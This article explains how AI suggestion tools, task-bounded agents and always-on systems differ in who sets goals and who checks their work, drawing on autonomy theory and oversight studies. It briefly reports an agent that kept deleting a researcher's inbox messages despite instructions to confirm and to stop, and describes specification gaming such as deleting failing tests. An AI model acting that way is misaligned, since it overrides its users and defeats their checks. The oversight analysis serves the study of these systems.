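# AI Suggestion Tools, Task-Bounded Agents and Continuously Operating Systems: How They Are Told Apart

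## What are the three kinds of system?

People commonly sort AI systems that help with programming, correspondence, research and other work into three kinds, according to how much the systems do before a person steps in. A suggestion tool proposes text, code or a decision, which takes effect only if a person adopts it. Companies often sell these tools as assistants or copilots. A task-bounded agent receives a task, chooses and takes the steps itself, and stops when it finishes or abandons the task. A continuously operating system, which vendors call an "always-on" or "persistent" agent, stays in service between tasks and can begin work without a new human request.

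An email suggestion tool drafts a reply, which is not sent until the user presses send. A task-bounded agent might be told to find an hour next week that suits five people and invite them, and it stops once the invitations are out. A continuously operating system works under a standing goal, an open-ended instruction such as "keep this inbox in order", which has no completion point because new messages keep arriving. It can act on a message whenever it arrives, even at three in the morning.

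The three kinds of system differ in who decides the goals, how a person checks the work, and how long the system runs without human input. The user of a suggestion tool decides on every step and can check each proposal before it takes effect, so the tool may run for seconds without input. The user of a task-bounded agent hands over one task at a time and can look over the finished work, which may take the agent hours. The owner of a continuously operating system sets a standing goal from which the system derives its own tasks, and may see only an occasional report while the system runs indefinitely.

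This three-way division is a convenience that isn't based on a standard set of definitions, and researchers have not agreed even on what "agent" means. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out that the word can cover a system that invokes tools, one that independently pursues an objective over several steps, and one that adapts its behaviour over time. The three kinds also describe deployments, meaning systems set up for a particular use, so the same model can be used in all three.

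### Models, tools and loops

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer a question or complete a half-written computer function, producing its output one fragment at a time. Because it produces only text, a model alone cannot open a file, send a message or look up today's prices. It also has no access to earlier exchanges unless other software includes them in its input.

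Tool calls let a model act. Developers give the model descriptions of tools, which are functions such as "search the web", "read this file" or "run the tests". The model can then respond with a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, and conventional software runs the tool. Lassiter and Bent describe a tool call as a response that triggers a tool to run.

In an agent loop, the result of each tool call returns to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a model that opens a web page, downloads a file, runs a command to manipulate the file, and views the output in a browser. The user can interrupt at any point. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, with feedback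 from their environment. Feedback such as a failed test or an error message shows that the last step went wrong. The loop usually ends when the task is complete, but developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, and some have the agent pause at set points for a person's judgement.

The software that runs this loop is the harness. It supplies the tools and memory, passes results back to the model, and enforces permissions. If the model asks to delete a folder, the harness can carry out the request, refuse it, or wait for a person to approve it. Harnesses also compensate for weaknesses in particular models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit, the most text it can take in at once, so engineers made the harness reset the context. Such assumptions about what a model cannot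 do become outdated as models improve. The harness also largely determines which of the three kinds a system belongs to. Developers can turn a suggestion tool into a task-bounded agent without changing the model, by letting the harness execute what the model proposes.

A system that combines a model with tools may be a workflow or an agent. In Anthropic's terms, a workflow follows paths that a programmer wrote in advance, while in an agent the model directs the process. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a quarterly report. It might read customer records, query the financial database, fetch competitors' figures from the web, draw charts and email the result. If a programmer fixed the order of those steps and used the model only to write the summary, the system would be a workflow. The agent may take a different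 route on the next run, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen the number of steps range from a handful to thousands. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for problems in which nobody can foresee how many steps the work will need. Agents cost more, however, and their errors compound from one step to the next.

Workflows do not fit neatly into the three kinds. A scheduled workflow can run every night for years without human input, even though no model chooses any of its steps.

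### One job under three arrangements

Most software projects depend on third-party components, pieces of code that other people write and maintain. Components are released in numbered versions, and an old version may contain a security flaw that a later one fixes. Somebody has to update the project's components continually, and sometimes an update breaks the project because the new version behaves differently. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code, a service named Dependabot raises an alert when a project uses a component with a known vulnerability.

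The first kind of system is a suggestion tool. Suppose Dependabot detects a problem and raises an alert. The team can assign the alert to a named person with permission to change the code, as GitHub explained in *Dependabot alert assignees are now generally available* (2026). That developer asks a coding assistant for help, and it proposes a newer version and the lines that need to change. The developer decides whether the proposal is sensible, edits the code, runs the project's tests and merges the change into the project. Nothing more happens until the developer turns to the next alert.

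A month later GitHub added a second option, which *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) describes. A person can now assign the alert to a coding agent. The agent reads the security advisory, examines how the project uses the component, and opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that waits for somebody to review and merge it. If the update makes tests fail, the agent tries to fix them. The agent chooses and writes the fix, but people pick the task and decide whether to merge the result, after which the agent's job is over.

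Verification can have two stages. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that fixes flaws that alerts report in a project's own code, as opposed to its components. The agent reruns the original analysis to confirm that its fix closes the alert, and only then opens a pull request for a person to review. The reviewer still has to judge whether the change suits the rest of the project.

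Now suppose the team sets up a continuously operating system with the standing goal of keeping all components current and free of known vulnerabilities, and permission to merge small updates. When a new advisory arrives overnight, the system selects a version, edits the code, runs the tests and merges the change if they pass. It leaves any major upgrade for a person to approve. Then it records what it did and waits. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that such agents use the same core loop as other agents and spend most of their time asleep. An event or a timer wakes them, whereas most agents run only when a user sends a message. *Long-running agents*, from the documentation of the cloud-computing company Cloudflare, similarly describes agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes".

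| | Suggestion tool | Task-bounded agent | Continuously operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices the problem? | Dependabot | Dependabot; a person assigns the alert | The system, on an alert or a timer |
| Who chooses the fix? | The developer, from a proposal | The agent | The system, within limits the team has set |
| Who applies it? | The developer | The agent writes it; a person merges it | The system, for small updates |
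| Who verifies it? | The developer, with tests | Tests, then a human reviewer | Tests; a person for major upgrades |
| What happens next? | Nothing until the developer acts | The agent stops | The system waits for the next event |

The row on verification matters because agents choose vulnerable components somewhat more often than people do. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 changes to components in GitHub pull requests, 53,277 of them by agents. Agents selected vulnerable versions in 2.5% of cases and humans in 1.6%. Fixing these selections required a major-version upgrade, the kind most likely to break other code, in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of the humans'. Because the data are observational, part of the difference may reflect which jobs people give to agents. Still, a team that removes the human reviewer needs to replace that review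 with another check.

An instruction to the model is a weak safeguard. One security guide recommends telling coding agents to prefer the latest stable release of a component, but *YUL* (2026) objects that a prompt cannot enforce this. It proposes a check outside the model that consults the public registry of releases and blocks outdated versions. In the test runs that involved an outdated version, agents ended up with the latest release in 39 of 42 cases with Anthropic's Opus model and 52 of 54 with a DeepSeek model. The check covers only whether a version is outdated, so a reviewer or a further test would have to catch any flaws in the newest release.

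### Agency and autonomy

Agency and autonomy are different properties, but they are easy to confuse in this example because the continuously operating system has both wide powers and little supervision. Agency is the capacity to act on an environment towards a goal, and depends partly on the tools available. Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement in a given deployment.

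Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use two hypothetical agents to distinguish agency from autonomy. The first can only use a calculator, so its agency is low, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of calculations unsupervised, so its autonomy is high. The second has many tools and asks its user for feedback as it works, so it has more agency and less autonomy than the first. People who have to control such systems can therefore limit agency and autonomy separately. Removing an agent's web browser reduces what it can do, while requiring approval before each purchase leaves its tools in place but reduces how far it can go by itself.

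Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, because developers can keep the model, tools and environment constant and still vary how much the user takes part, from operating the agent to only observing it. Their definition differs from the one above in two respects. First, it concerns the extent to which an agent is *designed* to work without its user, whereas a deployment can differ from its design, for instance when a user approves every request unread. Second, their "user" may be another AI agent, so an agent that constantly consults a second agent would have low autonomy by their definition, even if no human ever looked at either.

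### Where the three questions come apart

A system can run all day and have permission only to read. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". A dot can look for useful information before its user has asked for anything, which OpenAI calls proactive research. According to the OpenAI help page quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot in this mode may read the sources its user has opened to it and keep notes for itself, but its research tools give it no direct way to message anyone else, alter anything in a connected app, or operate a browser or computer. A dot counts as a continuously operating system because of how long it runs without human input, but in this mode it resembles a suggestion tool in what it can change.

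Those limits apply only to proactive research. When the same dot is assigned work, it can use its own browser and cloud computer, so the answers to the three questions can change within a day for the same product.

A system can also start a task on its own but wait for a person's approval before the result takes effect. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* relays OpenAI's account of a dot that noticed its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. Without being assigned the task, it prepared the invoice, then sent it once the user approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes a similar case in which a dot spots a price cut on a recently bought television, checks the shop's price-match policy, and requests a refund only after the user agrees.

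Conversely, a person may give an agent a fully detailed task and leave it to take thousands of steps overnight with nobody watching. It is still a task-bounded agent, because it stops when the task is done.

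## Who decides the goals?

Giving a system a goal involves several decisions: choosing the final aim, dividing it into subgoals, picking the next task, deciding when to start, and judging when the work is finished. A person can hand over some of these decisions and keep the rest.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a literature review, a survey of published research on a subject. Someone working with a search engine types the queries, reads the papers, looks through their bibliographies, and writes and edits the text. A suggestion tool might propose search terms or draft a paragraph, but the researcher still makes the decisions at each step. A more agentic system needs only the topic and looks for related work by itself. Its user does not have to specify which papers are relevant, and may not be able to.

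A continuously operating system might have the standing goal of keeping the review up to date, which it can never finish while people keep publishing. The researcher chose the subject, but the system decides whether a new paper deserves a paragraph and when to write it.

| Decision | Suggestion tool | Task-bounded agent | Continuously operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final aim | The person | The person | The person, as a standing goal |
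| Subgoals | The person, sometimes from a proposal | The agent | The system |
| Next task | The person | The person | The system |
| When to start | The person | The person | The system, on an event or timer |
| When the work is finished | The person | The agent, though a person may reject the result | The system for each task; the standing goal has no end |

Some deployments depart from this pattern. Code-completion software offers suggestions while the programmer types, so it chooses when to suggest something, but the programmer decides whether to accept it. An owner who sets a timer for six every morning has chosen when the system starts, whereas a system that can set its own timer makes that choice itself. An agent also has to decide when to stop, and it can get this wrong, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it ended tasks too early near its context limit.

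### Choosing means and choosing ends

Researchers separated the choice of means from the choice of ends long before language models could use tools. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Castelfranchi (1995) distinguished executive autonomy from motivational autonomy, which he later also called goal autonomy. A system with goal autonomy has its own goals, while one with executive autonomy decides how to pursue a goal that somebody else has set, like a drone that picks its own route to an assigned destination.

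In the lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), Castelfranchi describes autonomy as a relation: a system is autonomous from someone in particular, for a given goal and in a given context. For example, if a developer assigns a security alert to a coding agent, the agent is autonomous from the developer in choosing the fix, but not in choosing the alert or merging the result.

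The same slides define goal adoption as an agent coming to have a goal because it believes another agent has it, and keeping the goal only as long as the other agent does. Adoption does not require altruism. Castelfranchi cites Adam Smith's baker, who provides our dinner out of regard for his own interest. The baker has goal autonomy because he has his own reason for taking up the customer's goal. A coding agent needs no such reason to take up an alert, because its developers built it to follow instructions.

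Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, expressed a similar distinction in Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software. Their hierarchy has three levels, each of which adds one ingredient:

- An *object* has a set of actions of which it is capable and a set of attributes, meaning perceivable features.
- An *agent* is an object together with at least one goal. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment, which the notation represents as a set of attributes.
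- An *autonomous agent* is an agent together with at least one motivation. A motivation is any desire or preference that can lead to the generation and adoption of goals and that affects how the agent goes about satisfying them.

Luck and d'Inverno set very low requirements for an agent. A coffee cup qualifies while it holds somebody's coffee, because it serves that person's purpose. When it no longer serves anyone's purpose, it is just an object again. The cup's goal comes from a person, but if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno therefore need some agents that generate goals from motivations, such as greed. Greed doesn't describe a particular state of the world, but it may give rise to a goal that does, such as robbing a bank.

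In the formal definitions, an agent selects its actions by a function of its goals, perceptions and environment: actions = *f*(goals, perceptions, environment). In an autonomous agent, motivations determine that function, so *f* = *g*(motivations). If the motivations change, the agent may act differently even when its goals, perceptions and environment stay the same.

By these definitions, the coding agent is only an agent. A person supplied its goal, which is a describable state in which the project's alert is closed and its tests pass. Luck and d'Inverno wrote that the programs of their day "lack goal-generating motivations" and that software agents adopt their users' goals.

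The continuously operating system that keeps a project's components up to date is harder to classify. Its standing goal describes a state of the project, as a goal should, but it also generates a new goal whenever an advisory arrives, as a motivation does. Luck and d'Inverno discuss a similar factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (maintaining its power level) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its power runs low, the robot may drop the goal of fitting tyres and generate the goal of recharging. They call the robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its environment, although somebody presumably decided that it should keep its batteries charged.

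If the robot is autonomous, the system that maintains components is arguably autonomous too. But Luck and d'Inverno describe motivations as non-derivative and governed by internal, inaccessible rules, whereas the owner of a continuously operating system wrote its standing goal and can read and change it. The standing goal is therefore more like an adopted goal, even though it produces tasks as a motivation would.

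Luck and d'Inverno, unlike Castelfranchi, treat autonomy as absolute, so a system either has it or lacks it, whatever the context. In a later short paper, *Autonomy*, they accept independence, which comes in degrees, as a weaker notion for practical work. How long a system runs without human input is a measure of independence, but a system could run for a long time without having chosen any of its goals. Chan and colleagues describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency. The 1995 hierarchy rules out this combination because it requires a system to be an agent before it can be autonomous.

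### How much the instruction leaves open

An agent that never chooses its final goal may still decide a great deal. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) lists discretion as a kind of autonomy separate from goal autonomy. How much discretion an agent has depends largely on how much its instructions leave out.

Chan and colleagues call this property underspecification, meaning the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers provide without being told concretely how. They compare it to principal–agent theory, the study of how one party, the principal, delegates tasks to another, the agent, which has different information and incentives. The principal does not tell the agent how to complete the task. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopts underspecification as one of four properties that loosely characterise such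 systems, along with direct impact on the world, goal-directedness and long-term planning.

The definition concerns means, but a short instruction usually leaves part of the goal open too. An agent told to find an hour that suits five people may find that there isn't one. It then has to ask, or decide for itself whose absence matters least. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) give a more serious example in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*. When an agent compiles evidence for a policy document, it makes what they call "discretionary micro-decisions" about which information to include and how to present it. An official assigned the task, but the agent's choices could affect which policy looks best supported.

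A system can also satisfy an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes specification gaming, in which a system finds an easier, unintended way to achieve the objective it was given. A coding agent told to make all tests pass, for example, might delete the ones that fail. The document attributes such behaviour to a wrongly or incompletely specified task rather than to a fault in the learning algorithm. The agent can work towards something its user did not want without any motivation of its own.

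Goal complexity is how difficult a goal is, which is separate from underspecification, or how much a person leaves unsaid. It is one of four dimensions on which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They consider a goal more complex if it takes more steps, offers more choices at each step, divides into subgoals that depend on one another, or requires trade-offs, as when a drone must search the widest area on the least energy. Constraints also add complexity, because achieving one thing while preventing another is harder than achieving the first alone.

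Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale starts at GC.0, for systems that pursue no goal. At GC.1 an agent pursues a single goal fairly directly, and at GC.2 it needs a more complex sequence of actions. An agent at GC.3 can break a complex goal into subgoals, and one at GC.4 can balance and sequence many subgoals that may themselves be difficult. GC.5 is for agents that can also generate their own goal structures without limit and interpret underspecified objectives. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, at GC.2 because it pursues the single goal of winning through a complex sequence of moves. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and Waymo's self-driving car at GC.4.

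Goal complexity is a poor guide to who decides the goals, as the Waymo rating shows. The car plans routes, avoids obstacles, and balances safety against speed and comfort, but the passenger chooses the destination. Conversely, a very simple program could pick its own trivial goals at random. GC.5 also combines interpreting vague requests with originating goals, although a system can do the first competently without doing the second.

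Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention Kolmogorov complexity as one possible measure of a goal's complexity. Here it means the length of the shortest possible description of the goal and the conditions for achieving it. "Keep this inbox in order" is a short instruction, but a full description of an orderly inbox would have to cover which messages are urgent, which senders matter and what the owner would never want deleted. The system has to supply whatever the instruction leaves out, so it decides most when a complex goal comes with a brief instruction.

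### Do current systems set their own goals?

Descriptions of agentic AI often suggest that the systems set their own goals. Franklin and Graesser's much older definition, quoted by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, describes an autonomous agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda". *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed articles, contrasts agentic AI, which it calls proactive, with generative AI that waits for a prompt. It also quotes Singapore's January 2026 framework for governing agentic AI, in which agents plan and act over several steps to achieve a "user-defined goal". Both descriptions can be accurate, because people use "setting goals" to mean three different things.

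Most often, the system derives subgoals from a request. An agent fixing a vulnerable component, for example, may set a subgoal of finding which functions call that component. Castelfranchi's slides list reasoning as one of several origins of goals. Through reasoning, a planner discovers instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to something else. Choosing these goals requires only executive autonomy, and current agents clearly set goals in this sense.

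A continuously operating system can also derive whole tasks from a standing goal. Nobody asked it to deal with last night's advisory in particular, and it chose both the task and when to do it. This goes further than planning within a single request, but the task still depends on something the owner wants. Castelfranchi's definition of adoption suggests checking this by asking whether the system would still have any reason to do the task if the owner withdrew the standing goal. It would have no reason to update a component without that goal.

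OpenAI's account of a dot that prepared a forgotten invoice is less clear-cut, because the user had apparently never mentioned invoices. The dot came up with the task itself, but it did so by inferring that the user would want to be paid, a goal the user could be expected to have.

The claim that a system decides its own goals is strongest for projects that nobody requested. If an owner tells a system to work on whatever it likes, the system has to choose a goal. Examples include Headlong and some persistent coding agents. To establish that a project is self-chosen, an observer would have to rule out that it serves an earlier instruction, a standing goal or something the system inferred the user wanted. A long unattended run is no evidence either way, since an agent can spend all night on subgoals of one detailed request.

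### Where a goal came from and who controls it now

One objection is that every goal a system pursues, even in projects it chose itself, seems to trace back to people, because a developer trained the model, somebody wrote its instructions and somebody switched it on. Chan and colleagues quote a version of this view from Johnson and Verdicchio, who hold that the designers of a computational artefact control how it behaves.

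The objection is right that the goals come from outside the system. But if an external origin disqualified a goal from being a system's own, people would have few goals of their own either, since Castelfranchi's list of origins includes evolution, learning, orders and social norms alongside design. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a changing framework of factors always influences what can be up to an agent, and characterises autonomy by how this framework restricts it. Freedom from outside influence is therefore not a sensible requirement.

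Setting a system's goal is different from controlling what it does now. An owner who wrote a standing goal in January and has not looked at it since is the source of what the system does in June, but is not choosing its tasks. The owner may still be able to choose them if they can see what the system has selected, replace it, or cancel the standing goal and have the work stop. Designers can also influence a system that nobody is currently directing. Luck and d'Inverno point out in their later paper that, by definition, nobody can control a strongly autonomous agent from outside, but designers can give it motivations that constrain its behaviour from within.

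A model may have some control over which goals it adopts even if the standards it uses to choose them came from someone else. Castelfranchi thought that an autonomous agent needs this control, and a model seems to exercise it when it declines a user's harmful request. But the standard it applied probably came from its developer's training, so the refusal is evidence of some autonomy from the user and much weaker evidence of autonomy from the developer.

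Chan and colleagues reject the idea that developers fully control how these systems behave, but they insist that recognising a system's agency does not shift moral responsibility away from people. They compare this to an employer who is liable for harm an employee causes because the employer was negligent in hiring them.

### Whether a system has goals at all

The discussion so far has assumed that these systems have goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has goals depends on choices the observer makes. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels for describing a system. The physical stance describes its physical properties, the design stance describes how it was designed to work, and the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to it. Roughly, Dennett thinks some systems are agents in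 the sense that the intentional stance is the most useful way to understand them.

Abel and colleagues start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer cannot apply any of these four conditions without first making other commitments, and they call these commitments a reference frame. The goal condition is the most troublesome, because an observer can describe anything that produces outputs as if it had a goal. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.

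There is a mathematical version of the same point in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. If the reward is zero for every action in every situation, all behaviour earns the same total and is therefore optimal. A zero reward thus fits any behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot identify the goal. Researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations, and that principle becomes part of the frame.

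The choice of boundary matters particularly for continuously operating systems, because it changes the answer to who decides when work begins. If the system includes only the model, the timer that triggers it each morning is part of the environment, and the model never starts anything. If the system also includes the harness, it starts its own work.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and offer neither a formal proof nor a mathematical definition of a frame. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but also suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide it. For example, it is far easier to predict a coding agent's next step by assuming that it is trying to get the tests to pass than by inspecting the model's internal numbers. Attributing ambitions to a rock, however, doesn't help anyone predict what it will do beyond what physics already explains.

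In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) gives an account of goals that depends less on the observer. It distinguishes true goals, which are internal representations that regulate behaviour, from mere functions, which are ends that behaviour serves without the agent representing them. On this account, a rock has no goals, regardless of who observes it. An instruction in a language model's input is a plausible candidate for such a representation, because changing the text changes what the agent does. Abel and colleagues could reply that deciding what counts as a representation is itself a choice of frame.

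Their argument does count against anyone who asserts or denies that a system has its own goals without giving a criterion. It also counts against Luck and d'Inverno's view that autonomy simply exists or does not. Luck and d'Inverno's own account of agency already depends on the observer. For example, a waiter may see a half-full cup of lemon tea as an agent storing a customer's drink or as an object to clear away.

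People can still answer the practical questions from records, provided they say where they draw the boundary. These questions include who wrote the instruction, who selected the task, what event started the work and who can cancel it. If a system started running at three in the morning and answered a message, its log can show which timer fired and who had set it. Readers can agree on this even if they disagree about whether the system wanted to answer.

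## Who checks the work?

A person can check an AI system's work before it takes effect, while the system is running, or afterwards. Early checks can prevent harm, but they take more of the person's time and rely on less information, since someone approving a plan hasn't yet seen its results. The table lists seven forms of checking in the order they happen, using the example of a system that tidies an inbox.

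| Form of checking | When it happens | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses or catches too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a suggestion | Before anything takes effect | A draft reply with the wrong date | Mistakes the person cannot recognise |
| Approving a plan | Before the work starts | A misunderstanding, such as a plan to delete newsletters the owner reads | Steps that depart from the plan or that nobody foresaw |
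| Approving each action | Before each action | The deletion of an important message | Harm from many actions that each look harmless |
| Watching, with power to interrupt | During the work | A series of deletions that is going wrong | Deletions made before the person noticed |
| Reviewing the finished result | After the task | Messages in the wrong folder | Side effects, such as an email the system has already sent |
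| Auditing logs | Days or weeks later | Patterns across many tasks, such as repeated opening of private messages | Harm already done, though an audit may prevent a repeat |
| Holding only an off-switch | When somebody hears of a problem | Harm that is still continuing | Everything that happened before the switch |

These forms correspond roughly to whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. A person who adopts suggestions or approves actions is in the loop, because the system cannot proceed without them. A person who approves a plan is in the loop only at the start. A person who watches and can interrupt the system is on the loop.

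Whether someone who reviews a finished result is in the loop depends on whether the result has already taken effect. A coding agent's draft pull request has no effect until somebody merges it, so the reviewer is in the loop for the merge even if nobody watched the agent work. If the system has already merged the change, the reviewer can only ask for a correction. Someone who only reads logs or can switch the system off could intervene in principle, but is out of the loop for nearly everything the system does.

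The power to approve or interrupt an agent's actions also has to work in practice. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only a prompt, and the harness did not enforce it.

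### Checking actions and checking outcomes

Checking an action means asking whether the system was allowed to take it, while checking an outcome means asking whether the result is right. A system can pass one check and fail the other. For example, an agent might book the right flight after reading private messages without permission, or book the wrong flight using only permitted actions.

An outcome can be hard to verify even if a person saw every action, partly because a person can see a command without seeing what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the study's 290 reports, and in 31 of them the approval prompts did not tell users enough.

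Omissions are harder to spot, because they leave no action to inspect. The log of an automated literature review may list every paper the agent opened, but not an important one it never found. A reviewer could discover the gap only by knowing the field or repeating the search. Other errors take time to appear, as when an updated component passes its tests but fails months later under unusually heavy use.

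Some outcomes are much easier to check than to produce. A program's tests may run in seconds, although they cover only the cases that somebody thought to test. A policy briefing has no equivalent test, and checking a briefing properly may take as much expertise as writing it.

### Why a check can be empty

A person can have full formal authority to check a system and still not check it effectively. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied people operating automated industrial processes, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves the operator with two jobs, monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and makes both harder. People can't pay close attention to a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. Their skills also fade without practice, so they may be least prepared when unusual conditions require them to take over.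 Adding an alarm doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must then notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

Her argument applies only partly to AI agents. Someone reviewing a pull request can choose when to read it and has the whole change in front of them, unlike an operator watching a live display. But rare failures can make a reviewer careless too. If 99 of an agent's 100 changes are fine, a reviewer who approves all of them unread will be right 99 times, and may not learn about the faulty one for months.

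*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this carelessness develops through automation bias and decision fatigue. Reviewers with automation bias trust automated output too much and stop keeping up their own understanding of the task, so they miss errors. Decision fatigue sets in when repeated approval requests lead reviewers to check each one less carefully, until they approve by reflex. People who approve an agent's every action may therefore have too much to do, unlike Bainbridge's operators, who had too little.

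### What people approve

Yan tested approval prompts in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of emails, appointments and an airport trip. The day's stated goals required 11 of these, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's recent bank transactions, went beyond them.

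Yan compared three arrangements:

- *Approval of every action.* The 34 participants in this group approved 96 of the 238 out-of-scope requests they saw, or 40%.
- *Automated review.* A model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that were out of scope. The 44 participants approved 142 of 308 out-of-scope requests, or 46%.
- *Rules set in advance.* The 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 out-of-scope requests that reached them, or 67%.

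Fatigue is unlikely to explain these results, since nobody made more than 18 decisions and the session took about 11 minutes. Participants also paid attention to what they were approving. In the group that had to review each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

It isn't clear that all these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not require it, but the person who assigned a task can also extend it, and some people would welcome $12 travel insurance. No real money or data was at stake. The experiment does show that approval prompts don't reliably hold a system to its original task, because people expand the task as they go. Writing rules in advance didn't solve this either, because participants left most of the decisions for later.

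The evidence for approval fatigue comes mainly from practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 80 of its 290 reports, users had let all actions through without prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. The Consensus also cites evidence that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often, so automatic approval does not always mean that nobody is watching.

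*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if each request uses up some of a person's attention, asking about everything could be less safe than asking about less. Microsoft told the same consultation that systems should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Somebody then has to decide which actions those are. Reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* who labelled 125 agent actions by risk agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

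Organisations can also test whether their reviewers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. It also proposes that nobody should approve output they benefit from, and that reviewers should regularly do the underlying work without AI, which addresses Bainbridge's worry about fading skills.

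### When there is more code to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. In the researchers' preferred estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, AI use accounts for only a 1.46-fold increase.

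Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company shifted much of the checking to software:

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
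| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Despite this, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, falling from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The data are much weaker evidence that review remained as good as before. A merge means only that a change passed review, so laxer review could keep the merge rate high. Reversals count only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so they miss many defects and outages and much hard-to-maintain code. The data cannot show whether the reversal rate stayed flat because automated review caught what people used to catch, because the human reviews the company lost had caught little, or because the damage had not yet appeared.

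A reviewer may also approve a change without comment because they read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Such approvals already covered about half of pull requests before the goal was set. However, the typical reviewer's silent approvals then roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month, as one would expect if reviewers had run out of time.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. After June 2025, they also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The decline in human review therefore affected the company's code in general. This decline may not be typical, since the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

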